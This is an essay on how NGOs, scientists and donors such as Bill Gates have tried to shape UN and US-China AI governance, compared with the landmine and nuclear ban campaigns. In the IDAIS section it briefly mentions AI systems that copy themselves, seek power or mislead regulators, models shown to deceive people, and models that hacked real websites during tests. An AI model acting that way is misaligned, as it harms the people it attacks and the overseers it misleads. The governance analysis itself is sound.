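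Another submission had no visible effect. The Global Priorities Institute's *Input to UN Interim Report on Governing AI for Humanity* urged the body to be more critical of openness in AI (the free release of models and code) and to spell out the risks. The final report still included open models among the shared resources that poorer countries need. The General Assembly later listed the development of open models among the Dialogue's topics.

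Formal status is also weak evidence of influence. In a submission to an American standards agency, the Future of Life Institute (2024) described itself as the Secretary-General's "designated civil society organization" for recommendations on AI governance. The title probably helped the institute gain access, but it does not show whether the institute changed any wording.

### From seven recommendations to two institutions

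The advisory body made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for technical standards, a network to build skills, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office inside the UN. It decided against recommending an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, although its terms of reference had raised the idea. The case for one "has not been made thus far", the members wrote, and governments had little interest in an expensive new organisation. They added that this could change if the risks became more serious, for example if developers seemed likely to build systems that nobody could contain.

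The body published its report on 19 September 2024, according to the United Nations' *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence Releases Proposals* (2024). Three days later, world leaders adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding UN agreement on digital policy, in which they decided to create the panel and the dialogue. Three days is far too short for a report to reshape a text that 193 states have negotiated, so any influence the body had came earlier. It had published an interim report in December 2023 and briefed member states in January, March and April 2024. The UN technology envoy's office, which ran the body's secretariat, also worked on the Compact.

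Testimony adds little evidence of the advisory body's influence. The OECD's *UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence (HLAB-AI)* (2025), a policy database entry submitted by a national contact point, says the recommendations "provided inspiration" to the states that adopted the Compact, but it quotes no negotiator. The safest conclusion is that the body helped make the panel and dialogue the obvious choice among ideas already in circulation.

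States then spent most of 2025 deciding what the two institutions would do, and they weakened both. The advisory body had wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year and let governments report serious AI incidents voluntarily. The General Assembly settled on one meeting a year of up to two days, and incident reports are not on the dialogue's list of topics. The advisory body had also wanted the panel to publish quarterly digests and special reports on new dangers, but the panel must publish only one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, with shorter briefs if it sees a need. Neither institution may cover military AI. Global Partners Digital objected that many systems have both civilian and military uses and so might escape scrutiny.

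In Geneva in July 2026, Secretary-General Guterres announced a Global Fund for AI and a network for building skills, which closely match two of the other recommendations among the seven. The fund's money has to come from others.

### What the NGOs asked for and what they got

The 2025 negotiations are the best place to look for NGO influence because one group of NGOs put its requests in writing early. Two weeks after the first draft appeared, seven organisations and three academics and policy experts wrote to the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, who were leading the talks. The table compares their letter, Article 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), with the resolution the General Assembly adopted on 26 August.

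| Request in April 2025 | Adopted in August 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Panel members keep disclosing conflicts of interest after appointment | Disclosure "on an ongoing basis" | Yes |
| A panel free of political influence | One expert panel instead of two committees; the Secretary-General proposes members and the Assembly appoints them | Partly |
| Dialogues in safer places than New York, such as Geneva | Launch in New York in 2025, then Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027 | Partly |
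| No outcomes negotiated by governments | Governments consult on "common understandings" | Partly |
| A defined role for the UN human rights office | None | No |
| A structured role for civil society | General references to "relevant stakeholders" | No |

The disclosure rule is the NGOs' strongest claim to influence. The first draft required candidates to disclose their interests only when nominated. In their letter, the NGOs asked for an "ongoing requirement", and the adopted wording is nearly the same. However, no official has publicly credited the letter, and diplomats could have copied a similar rule that the IPCC already had. Governments also gave up almost nothing by accepting the change.

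The dispute over negotiated outcomes is harder to judge. The May draft included a declaration on AI governance for the General Assembly to adopt, according to *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) from CADE, a project that helps civil society follow digital diplomacy. A June draft mentioned a full resolution, and the July text returned to a declaration. By August only the "common understandings" were left, which CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025) calls the most significant change in the final round.

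The NGOs had asked for something like this because they feared governments would write rules among themselves and shut everyone else out. But any government that opposed global AI rules would have wanted it too, and the United States has said it opposes them. Because a great power probably favoured the same result, the NGOs can claim little credit for it. They may even have made it easier to weaken the one part of the plan that could have led to agreed rules.

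Similar wording can also mislead when two texts draw on the same source. The CCIA (2025), a lobby group for technology companies, edited the first draft so that the panel would "promote" scientific "understanding" and build on existing research. The adopted resolution contains both ideas. Judged on wording alone, the lobby appears to have had about as much influence as the NGOs. But in 2024 the Compact had already given the panel the task of promoting scientific understanding, so the lobbyists and the diplomats may both have taken the wording from there.

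Expertise did not guarantee success either. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a university research group, designed a panel with a council of 40 member states above a committee of technical experts. This was a more detailed version of the two-part structure in the first draft, and states dropped both.

Access may explain much of this record. The United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists two sessions with outside groups, on 18 February and 2 April, and a dozen with governments. The NGOs' favourite feature, an independent committee to appoint the panel, entered the draft on 15 May. It was gone by 4 June, according to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025). Both changes came after the last session that NGOs could attend. Meanwhile, the G77 and China, a bloc that includes most developing countries, was insisting that member states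 should lead. NGOs could still telephone friendly delegations, but they were not present when governments traded clauses.

### Taking part in Geneva

NGOs could participate more when the Dialogue met in July 2026, though mostly by speaking and writing submissions. They had to be accredited and register by 25 June, and nobody could attend purely as an individual, according to Digital Watch's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* (2026) reports that more than 3,000 people took part, from 163 national delegations and over 1,000 other organisations, including NGOs, companies, universities and international bodies.

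In the months before the session, the two chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, held consultations online and in person. They asked for views on how to run the Dialogue as well as on AI. Civil society sent more written submissions than any other group. Over half of all submissions came from Asia and Africa, according to *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026).

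Aneja and Gupta, of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, found that concerns long familiar to NGOs, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, had reached a high-level forum. They also found no formal process for submissions to influence the outcome. The chairs alone wrote the 18-page summary, which was published in September. NGOs could submit evidence, but the chairs did not have to use it or explain why they left it out.

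Some of the closer contact took place at a separate meeting at the UN's Geneva headquarters. The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* describes the meeting, which was held by a coalition of NGOs, universities and the UN human rights office. About 180 people attended, including 70 from civil society and 19 from governments, and the Dialogue's chairs came to talk. The 2025 resolution gives the human rights office no role, but the meeting let NGOs work with it without waiting for states to include it. The office used the meeting to start a project on building human rights checks into the design of AI products.

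### Do states use NGOs for their own ends?

Sceptics see this history as evidence that governments use NGOs more than NGOs influence governments. Natorski argues that AI diplomacy looks open to everyone but that states keep the final say over agendas, negotiations and follow-up. A government can pay for a paper and later cite it as independent advice. It can also choose which NGOs to hear, pick the proposal it already liked and present the outcome as the result of wide consultation. The UN process fits this description fairly well. Thousands of people gave their views, then governments removed most of the features that would have given outsiders a formal role.

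Defenders of NGO work can accept much of this. Norm entrepreneurs have always needed a government to put their proposal forward, and a government will usually do so only if it gains something. Being useful to a state is therefore part of the method. But the state does not get everything it wants. A diplomat who uses an NGO's draft also adopts its definitions, and NGOs can later hold a government to its public praise of consultation. The rule on continuing disclosure will bind panel members regardless of why states accepted it.

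The two sides disagree most about decisions that require sacrifices from states. If NGOs succeed only where governments do not mind, the sceptics are right on the questions that matter for limiting frontier AI. The 2025 talks support them so far, since the clearest success was also one of those that required the least sacrifice. The second Dialogue, in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, offers a better test. Its chairs have to hold consultations among governments on the "common understandings" and must take contributions from others into account. NGOs have already put on record twice their demand for a firm place for the UN human rights office, in the April 2025 letter and again after Geneva in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report*. If the agreed text meets that demand despite resistance from states that want governments in charge, it will be much harder to argue that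 states would have done so anyway.

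## What can private diplomacy between Washington and Beijing achieve?

Some private groups bypass the UN and try to influence the American and Chinese governments directly, because any limit on frontier AI would need the consent of both. They bring together experts from the two countries or carry ideas between the two capitals. Diplomats call such unofficial meetings track 2 talks, or track 1.5 talks if officials attend in a private capacity. People who organize talks on AI often cite the meetings of nuclear scientists during the Cold War as a precedent.

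### Pugwash and the test ban

In July 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell released a manifesto that Albert Einstein had signed a week before his death. The signatories urged scientists to meet and assess the danger of nuclear weapons. Cyrus Eaton, who had made his fortune in American steel and railways, offered to pay for the meeting if they held it in his birthplace, the village of Pugwash in Nova Scotia. Twenty-two people from ten countries came in July 1957, including seven Americans, three Soviet citizens and a Chinese physicist.

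The scientists kept the village's name for their later conferences but distanced themselves from Eaton. He praised the Soviet government in public and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960. A year later, staff of a US Senate subcommittee described the conferences as useful to Soviet propaganda. The organisers looked for money elsewhere, partly so that the meetings would not be seen as his.

Pugwash's best-documented contribution to the test ban concerned verification. Instruments outside the Soviet Union could not reliably distinguish a small underground explosion from an earthquake, so Washington wanted to send inspectors, whom Moscow regarded as spies. At a Pugwash conference in London in September 1962, American and Soviet scientists jointly proposed sealed automatic seismic stations, or "black boxes", that would reduce the need for inspections. That December, Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev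 offered President Kennedy three such stations and two or three inspections a year.

The Americans insisted on more inspections, and the two sides never agreed on a number. The treaty they signed with Britain in August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but allowed them underground, so it needed no inspectors. It didn't need black boxes either, although that idea had reached a head of government within three months of being raised at a private meeting.

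In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), Matthew Evangelista makes a fuller case for the scientists' influence, especially on the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences. At the 1964 Pugwash conference in India, two American physicists argued that such defences would drive the other side to build more missiles. Soviet officials found this absurd at first. Premier Alexei Kosygin was still defending missile defence when he met President Johnson in 1967, but the Soviet Union accepted strict limits on it five years later.

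Other explanations fit the same events. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened both leaders less than a year before the test ban, and radioactive fallout had angered the public. Moscow also had reason to fear that the United States would win a race in missile defence. The overlap between scientists and officials makes these causes even harder to separate. Jerome Wiesner, for example, attended a Pugwash conference in Moscow in 1960 and became Kennedy's science adviser weeks later. The Nobel Committee gave Pugwash and its longtime leader, Joseph Rotblat, the 1995 Peace Prize, but the award does not establish what changed Khrushchev's mind.

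The Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental NGO, provided clearer evidence of what private diplomacy can do. In 1986 it agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to place seismic instruments near the main Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. American seismologists were working there within months, while the Reagan administration still opposed a complete ban on nuclear tests. Their presence showed that Moscow would admit foreign monitors. Governments finished negotiating a complete ban in 1996, but it has still not entered into force.

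### How talks on AI work

A convenor needs a partner that each government tolerates. In China this is usually a university or a state-backed institute, since independent groups have little room to operate there. In the United States it may be a think tank. Scott Singer, who co-directs the China AI Initiative at the Carnegie Endowment in Washington, convenes track 2 dialogues, according to his biography published with Singer and Munga's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

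Foundations usually pay for the travel, rooms and interpreters, though hosts may also contribute. When scientists from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), the best-known series of these talks, met in Venice in 2024, they used a house belonging to the Berggruen Institute, a think tank founded by the investor Nicolas Berggruen. The institute's magazine, Noema, then published their statement as *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*.

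Some talks include AI companies. Madhumita Murgia reported in the Financial Times in January 2024 that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Canadian developer Cohere had met Chinese experts twice in Geneva in 2023. The Shaikh Group, a mediation organisation, arranged the meetings, and the White House knew about them. The companies could describe how their systems worked, which government negotiators often cannot, but they had trade secrets to protect.

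Most IDAIS participants are senior scientists. *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, a page from the research non-profit FAR.AI, lists Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University among the signatories of the first three statements and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto among those of the second and third. Both have won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Signing a warning is less risky for a famous scientist than for a junior one, particularly in China.

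Organisers usually circulate a draft statement, and the group then argues over the wording in both languages. Participants sign as individuals and may refuse. Seeking so many signatures pushes the text towards what everybody can accept, but the wording a prominent Chinese scientist is willing to sign is a useful clue to what Beijing might tolerate.

The text reaches officials through briefings and participants who also advise governments. Bengio has taken part in IDAIS while chairing the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review that governments commissioned. He now also co-chairs the UN Panel. Xi wrote to Yao in June 2024 to mark his twenty years of teaching in China. The letter shows that Yao has standing with the leadership, but not that he and Xi have discussed a red line.

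The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have held a quieter dialogue since 2019, concentrating on military AI. John Allen, a retired American general, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led it in its early years, and both had easy access to officials. The two institutions exchanged papers and worked on a glossary of AI terms in English and Chinese, rather than aiming mainly for joint appeals. A glossary is useful because negotiators who promise "human control" without agreeing on what the phrase means can end up making different commitments.

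### What the scientists asked for

IDAIS held its first four meetings between 2023 and 2025. At the first, near Oxford in October 2023, the signatories asked governments to register models above a certain capability level and to require independent audits. They wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. They also asked governments to define red lines and make sure they could shut down any system that crossed one, including all its copies.

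In Beijing in March 2024, they wrote the red lines. No AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about its ability or likelihood to do any of these things.

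Vague terms make a prohibition of this kind hard to apply. BNN Bloomberg reported in *Bill Gates, alarmed by AI, has policy ideas he wants to discuss* (2026) that by August 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had hacked real websites during what their developers meant to be tests. Whether they crossed the Beijing line depends on what counts as "serious" loss and on whether a model acts on its own when a tester has told it to attack something, and the signatories had not given anyone the authority to decide.

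The IDAIS meeting in Venice in September 2024 dealt with enforcement. Its *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* called for emergency preparedness, research into independent verification and a "safety assurance framework" that would put the burden on developers to show their national authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. States could make access to their markets conditional on meeting global standards. The signatories also wanted an international body to coordinate plans for incidents, and accepted that states would eventually have to go further.

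In Shanghai in July 2025, the scientists turned to misalignment, the risk that an AI system pursues aims its makers did not intend. They cited evidence that models can deceive people, and asked for safety assurances before deployment, red lines that outsiders could verify, and more research on systems that are safe by design.

The series therefore moved from spending targets to a rough outline of a regulatory system. It also showed that leading Chinese and Western scientists could agree on that outline in writing. But scientists in both countries had already been worried, and none of the signatories could make a government or company do anything.

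### Did the talks lead to official agreements?

Biden and Xi agreed in Lima in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Experts in track 2 talks had been discussing human control of military AI for five years by then, so those talks could have influenced the agreement.

But Washington did not need a private meeting to come up with the sentence Biden took to Lima, because the idea was already American policy. The Pentagon's nuclear review of October 2022 committed the United States to keeping a human involved in every action critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made similar commitments, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

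China's consent is harder to explain. Beijing suspended official arms control talks in July 2024 over American weapons sales to Taiwan, yet four months later it accepted a commitment on nuclear weapons. Years of unofficial discussion may have convinced Chinese officials that the proposal was not a trap. The commitment also required China to give up little unless it planned to let a machine launch its missiles. Without testimony from a Chinese negotiator, we can say only that track 2 talks may have made the agreement easier to reach.

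Henry Kissinger, a private citizen and former secretary of state, has a better claim to have helped start the official talks. He met Xi in Beijing in July 2023, and in October he and the Harvard scholar Graham Allison published an article urging the two governments to discuss limits on AI. The following month, Biden and Xi agreed to hold talks, which led to the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Officials had their own reasons to want talks on AI, but few private visitors could have made the case to Xi in person.

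The official channel of 2026 began with the two presidents, who agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Tsinghua CISS, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*) during Trump's visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May (Fudan University, *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation*, 2026). The scientists' request in Venice for incident reporting and contingency plans may have directly influenced the White House, but this is unproven. The incident line that followed in September resembles that request, but it resembles older military hotlines just as closely, and the scientists had asked for a body that included many countries.

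### What Gates proposed

Bill Gates entered this field after the two governments had agreed to talk. On 26 August 2026 he published a nearly 6,000-word essay, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, on his website. The Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed long extracts as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates* (2026), and an American columnist's site carried an abridged version, *High tech leader demands restraints on AI*.

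Gates argues that earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI. The move from farms to offices took generations and created jobs that needed human thought, whereas AI can replace that thought. He expects AI to eliminate many jobs for good, let criminals with little skill carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and give governments more power to watch and kill people. The benefits in medicine and farming will arrive at the same time, so a country cannot take them first and deal with the harm later.

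Gates writes that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but he does not expect one because geopolitical and commercial pressure is too strong. He therefore mainly proposes building institutions to manage the changes AI brings. Each country would have a body able to set priorities across departments, since a labour ministry may understand unemployment but not the safety of a model. He compares the task with the American government's reorganisation after the 11 September 2001 attacks, and thinks AI will demand far more.

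National bodies would still leave countries exposed to dangers from abroad, so Gates also wants a new international organisation. It would combine elements of nuclear inspections, aviation rules and the agreements that protect the ozone layer. He did not draft a charter, and the three models work quite differently.

Nuclear inspectors check states' declarations about their nuclear material. AI inspectors might count advanced chips or visit data centres. In aviation, a UN agency sets safety standards and each government enforces them on its own airlines. A country can refuse entry to aircraft that don't meet the standards, which gives other countries a reason to comply. Governments could treat AI models the same way, much as the Venice signatories suggested.

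The 1987 Montreal Protocol phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members restricted trade with countries that stayed outside, paid poorer members to adapt, and tightened the schedule as the science improved. Similar payments could appeal to governments that want help with AI more than they want limits. But chemical companies could sell substitutes for the banned products, and nobody has a substitute for a frontier model.

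All three systems also had American support from the start. President Eisenhower proposed the nuclear agency, the United States hosted the conference that founded the aviation system, and the Reagan administration backed the ozone treaty. The precedents are useful for designing an institution, but of little use for founding one that Washington opposes. Gates accepts that the United States and China will need to cooperate to some extent. He wants the countries with leading developers and critical parts of the supply chain to "begin meeting now to set up shared norms", before competition makes cooperation harder.

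His most concrete idea, which he described in an interview with the technology news site GeekWire, was for governments to require monitoring of any model that can design new molecules, because such a model could help someone create a disease. The rule would cover free models as well as commercial ones, and developers would have to prevent users from copying a model and removing the monitoring. That last requirement would be technically hard to meet, because anyone who has a model's weights can usually change how it behaves.

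### The approach to Xi

Gates told Reuters that China might agree to restrict releases of potentially dangerous models if the United States did so first. "The whole world would go along with that," he said. He hoped to present his ideas to Xi in person, and his staff were trying to arrange a meeting during a trip to China tentatively planned for November, according to BNN Bloomberg, which carried the interview. China's foreign ministry did not immediately comment.

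Bill Gates had better access than most donors. Xi Jinping received him in Beijing in June 2023, Xi's first meeting with a foreign entrepreneur in years, and they discussed AI as well as health, according to ThePrint's *'Old friend': Chinese President Xi meets Bill Gates in Beijing*. China's two most senior diplomats, Wang Yi and Qin Gang, also attended, Fortune (2023) reported. The Gates Foundation had just pledged $50 million to support Chinese work on disease, as Space War's *Xi Jinping meets with 'old friend' Bill Gates in Beijing* (2023) noted. Gates returned to China in February 2026 for an event in Shanghai on health and development, according to GMT8 Press' *Bill Gates visited China again* (2026).

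By early December 2026 there was no public sign that the November meeting had taken place. Chinese state television publicised the 2023 meeting, so the silence suggests that Xi did not receive him, although they may have spoken privately or may still meet later.

Gates's prediction about China is partly plausible. Beijing already makes companies register public chatbots and submit them for security review, and Xi has repeatedly called for cooperation on safety. Some restrictions would suit the Chinese government. A ban on releasing the most powerful models for free download would be harder for it to accept, because Chinese companies have built much of their international following on such releases. Beijing might also suspect that an American proposal for such a ban was meant to protect American firms.

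Washington has not taken the first step either, so the prediction remains untested. Trump rejected global regulation of AI on the day of the Shenzhen summit, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

On 4 December Gates appealed to Congress, which could make the United States move first. His *My open letter to Congress about AI* proposed seven steps for the new Congress's first 100 days. The steps, listed in *Bill Gates hands Congress 7-step AI plan* (Marsano, 2026), include help for displaced workers, rules for children's AI companions, a central federal body for AI policy, and investment in defences against cyberattacks and biological threats.

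Gates's step on powerful models comes closest to what he had in mind for China. Developers would give the government their safety evaluations before release, and could not release sufficiently powerful models in a form that lets users remove the safeguards. Regulators could enforce both rules. Gates also asked for cooperation with China and other countries on cyber and biological risks, with progress by the time Trump hosts the G7 summit in 2027 (Fried, 2026, *Bill Gates wants new Congress to make AI a top priority*). Congress can pass the domestic rules without Xi, so this part of the plan no longer depends on a meeting in Beijing.

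### How people responded

Gates's warning about the dangers of AI has drawn more public agreement than his proposal for a global body. In the week of his letter, Senator Bernie Sanders called on the United States to treat AI as a national emergency, and the head of a large teachers' union demanded a pause in developing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks. Fried presents these as part of a growing number of calls for restraint. Neither demand amounts to support for an international organisation. The Dukakis Institute, an American NGO, did welcome Gates's institutional proposals and presented them as common ground with its own programme for AI governance.

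Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, thought Gates was right about the problems but wrong about some of the solutions. He said that existing US agencies need better policies and that new agencies are unnecessary. Waiting for global agencies is also hard to reconcile with Gates's own warning that there is no time to move slowly. Etzioni worried that American restraint, including the taxes on AI that Gates proposes, could let competitors pull ahead or push users towards Chinese models, according to Hutchinson (2026), in *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription*.

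The point about speed is fair if governments do nothing until the new body exists. Gates partly answers it in his December letter by asking for national rules straight away. He made the point about competitors himself in 2023, when he told ABC News that pausing only "the good guys" would probably backfire. A rule that both countries adopted would avoid the problem, but a country that adopts one in the hope that the other will follow runs that risk until the other does.

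Gates's reputation also affects his ability to spread his message. In June 2026 he answered questions from a congressional committee investigating the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. He has not been accused of wrongdoing. GeekWire reported that when a reporter asked whether the matter could undercut his warning about AI, he compared it to the Microsoft antitrust trial and his divorce, which had also made it harder for him to speak out.

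### Objections to private diplomacy

Unofficial participants can mislead a government about what the other side will accept. Khrushchev made his 1962 offer of two or three inspections because conversations between Soviet and American negotiators and scientists had led him to believe Washington would agree, and he was angry to learn that it would not. A Chinese official could similarly mistake an American scientist's signature on a red line for a hint about US policy. The risk is smaller when participants say plainly that they speak for themselves and officials on both sides hear the same account. Some risk remains because governments take an interest in these talks when they seem to reveal something about the other side.

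Private diplomacy is harder because the two delegations are not equally close to their governments. An American professor may have no contact with the White House, while a Chinese counterpart will often need approval to travel and may report back afterwards. Critics say Beijing can use these meetings to deliver its message to people who cannot speak for Washington. Defenders reply that participants close to the government are the ones worth talking to. An independent Chinese academic might speak more freely but be less able to tell an American how Chinese officials think about losing control of AI.

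A government can also use talks as cover for delay, attending and praising cooperation while it carries on building. This is not a strong objection, because the other side can keep acting while it talks, as Washington did when it tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The drawback of unofficial talks is mostly the time they take from participants, unless politicians cite them as a reason to put off rules at home.

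Intelligence gathering is a more practical worry in talks about AI than it was with seismic stations. A researcher who explains how to test a model for dangerous abilities may also reveal how to build them, and a company engineer knows things that a rival laboratory would pay for. Convenors can limit the agenda to published work, incident procedures and definitions, but they then lose some of the technical detail that would make verification credible. Governments would therefore have to handle the most sensitive exchanges themselves.

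A donor has no mandate to negotiate. Voters did not elect Gates, and he cannot promise that the United States will restrict any AI model. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private American citizens to negotiate without authority with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, although no one has ever been convicted under it. Gates's defenders can answer that he sought to persuade Xi, not to sign an agreement, and that he wants elected representatives and the public to shape the solutions.

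A private citizen can carry messages between rival leaders when a government backs him. In April 1963 Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor, visited Khrushchev with Kennedy's encouragement and tried to convince him that the quarrel over inspections was an honest misunderstanding. He then reported back to Kennedy, who was looking for a way to restart the test-ban talks. Cousins had no authority to settle the number of inspections, but both leaders knew whose message he carried. Gates had no such backing when he sought his meeting with Xi. When a GeekWire reporter asked him in August whether he had taken his proposals to the Trump administration, he replied that perhaps the reporter could tell him whom to approach there.

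## Have NGOs and willing states made weapons treaties without the great powers?

When great powers have refused to accept limits on weapons, campaigners have helped willing governments write a treaty without them and open it to all states. This produced bans on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and nuclear weapons in 2017. Since 2013 campaigners have also sought a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention, but they do not have one. In all three cases Russia has mattered as much as the United States and China.

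### The landmine ban

An anti-personnel mine explodes when someone steps on it, and can still do so decades after a war ends. In the mid-1990s the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which looks after the laws of war, estimated that mines killed or injured about 2,000 people a month. Most were civilians in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Afghanistan. Six NGOs, including Human Rights Watch, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in 1992. Some fitted artificial limbs or cleared minefields, so they could bring surgeons, deminers and survivors to meet ministers.

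Governments first took the problem of landmines to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on arms that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a proposal. Their talks ended in May 1996 with rules on the use of mines but no ban. Mines had to be detectable, and those scattered by aircraft or artillery had to self-destruct, but states could put off some of these requirements for nine years.

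That October, Canada invited governments that favoured a ban to Ottawa. Lloyd Axworthy, its foreign minister, closed the meeting by asking them to come back in December 1997 to sign a treaty that nobody had yet written. He had not consulted most of Canada's allies. Austria wrote a draft, and Norway hosted the final negotiation in September 1997. The campaign attended, and the rules let two-thirds of the states decide.

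The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, a nine-year delay, and permission to keep the small mines that protect its anti-tank mines. The other states refused, and the United States withdrew. In December 122 states signed the treaty, but Russia and China did not.

The campaign and its coordinator, Jody Williams, won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. They could not have secured the treaty without Axworthy, because an NGO cannot convene a treaty conference. Canada also relied on the campaign's members, who knew which governments were wavering and could embarrass them at home.

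### What the landmine ban changed

The United States kept the right to use anti-personnel mines but hardly used them. In the three decades after the 1991 Gulf War, its forces appear to have used one, in Afghanistan in 2002. The country has made none since 1997, and it moved stocks out of Norway, Italy and Spain after they joined the treaty. China said its stockpile, once an estimated 110 million mines, had fallen below five million. Worldwide, the number of countries making anti-personnel mines dropped from more than 50 to about a dozen.

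Adam Bower's *Norms Without the Great Powers* (2017) treats this kind of restraint as evidence that a treaty can influence states that reject it. The timing only partly supports this view. Congress stopped American exports of mines in 1992, five years before the treaty, so that decision may be due to the campaign rather than the treaty. The end of the Cold War had also cut the flow of weapons to civil wars in Africa and Asia.

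The effect on casualties is clearer. The campaign's own monitoring project, Landmine Monitor, counted fewer than 4,000 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2013. The old figure of 2,000 a month was an estimate, while the new figures count only recorded cases, so the true fall may be smaller than it looks, but it is too large for this difference to explain all of it. Casualties then rose again, to more than 6,000 in 2024.

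War in Europe has damaged the ban badly. Russia has mined large parts of Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 President Biden approved sending American mines to Ukraine, which had promised under the treaty never to use them. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland then left the treaty between December 2025 and February 2026, saying they might need mines to slow a Russian invasion. Finland had destroyed about a million mines to comply with the treaty. Norway, which also borders Russia, decided to stay.

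Ukraine could not withdraw in the same way, because a withdrawal does not take effect while the departing state is at war. In July 2025 it announced that it was suspending the treaty instead, although the text has no provision for suspension.

About 160 states remain members. In December 2025 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 159 votes to 1, with Russia opposed and 19 states abstaining, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The departures still show that the ban was weakest among states that expected to fight a land war. They also show that members had taken it seriously, since a government that thought the treaty meaningless would not bother to give six months' notice before breaking it.

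### The nuclear ban

A doctors' organisation founded the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) in Australia in 2007. ICAN deliberately copied the landmine campaign. Its members talked about burns, radiation and the collapse of hospitals instead of deterrence, and asked for a ban first and disarmament later. Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted three conferences on these effects in 2013 and 2014.

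This time the sympathetic governments used the UN General Assembly, where a majority can start negotiations, so they did not need a separate conference of invited states. The Assembly voted for negotiations in December 2016 by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions. The United States and Russia voted against, and China abstained. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the treaty. The Netherlands, which took part because its parliament insisted, cast the only vote against, and Singapore abstained.

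None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part, and neither did any other NATO member, not even Norway, which had hosted the first of the three conferences. By October 2025, 95 states had signed and 74 had become parties, according to the United Nations, but none of them had nuclear weapons.

The treaty has not clearly changed the conduct of nuclear-armed states. They are modernising their arsenals, and China is enlarging its own. Supporters point to smaller effects. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, decided in January 2018 to sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons. In November 2022 the leaders of the G20, including those of the United States and China, called the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible", five months after the treaty's members had condemned such threats. But Russia had been making nuclear threats over Ukraine all year, which gave the G20 reason to object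 even without the treaty.

The best evidence that a ban might have some force comes from the United States, its strongest opponent. Before the vote in 2016, American officials sent their NATO allies a note urging them to oppose and boycott the negotiations. They warned that a ban could disrupt joint defence arrangements even if the United States never joined. They would hardly have done this if they had expected the ban to have no effect, although a treaty can complicate an alliance without removing any weapons.

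### The campaign against killer robots

A group of NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. Human Rights Watch co-founded it and supplied its first coordinator, Mary Wareham, who had worked on landmines. By 2024 the coalition had grown to more than 250 organisations in 70 countries (Human Rights Watch, *Killer Robots*, 2024).

Private donors indirectly paid much of the early cost. Human Rights Watch refuses government money, and in 2010 the financier George Soros pledged it $100 million over ten years. The coalition has also drawn on foundations and on governments that want a treaty. The Future of Life Institute, which received a large gift from Buterin, runs its own programme on autonomous weapons alongside the coalition.

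Scientists helped the campaign by warning about a weapon that hardly existed, a kind of expert help that the landmine campaigners had never needed. In July 2015 the institute published an open letter against an arms race in autonomous weapons. Stephen Hawking, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed it, as did thousands of AI researchers. Two years later, 116 founders of robotics and AI companies appealed to the UN.

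The letters received wide press coverage but did not bind their signatories. In 2025 Hassabis, one of them, co-wrote the post that introduced Google's revised AI principles, which no longer ruled out work on weapons.

Governments began discussing autonomous weapons at the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) in Geneva in May 2014. They agreed on eleven general principles in 2019 but still had not decided to negotiate when Austria took the matter to the UN General Assembly in 2023.

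### Four years of votes

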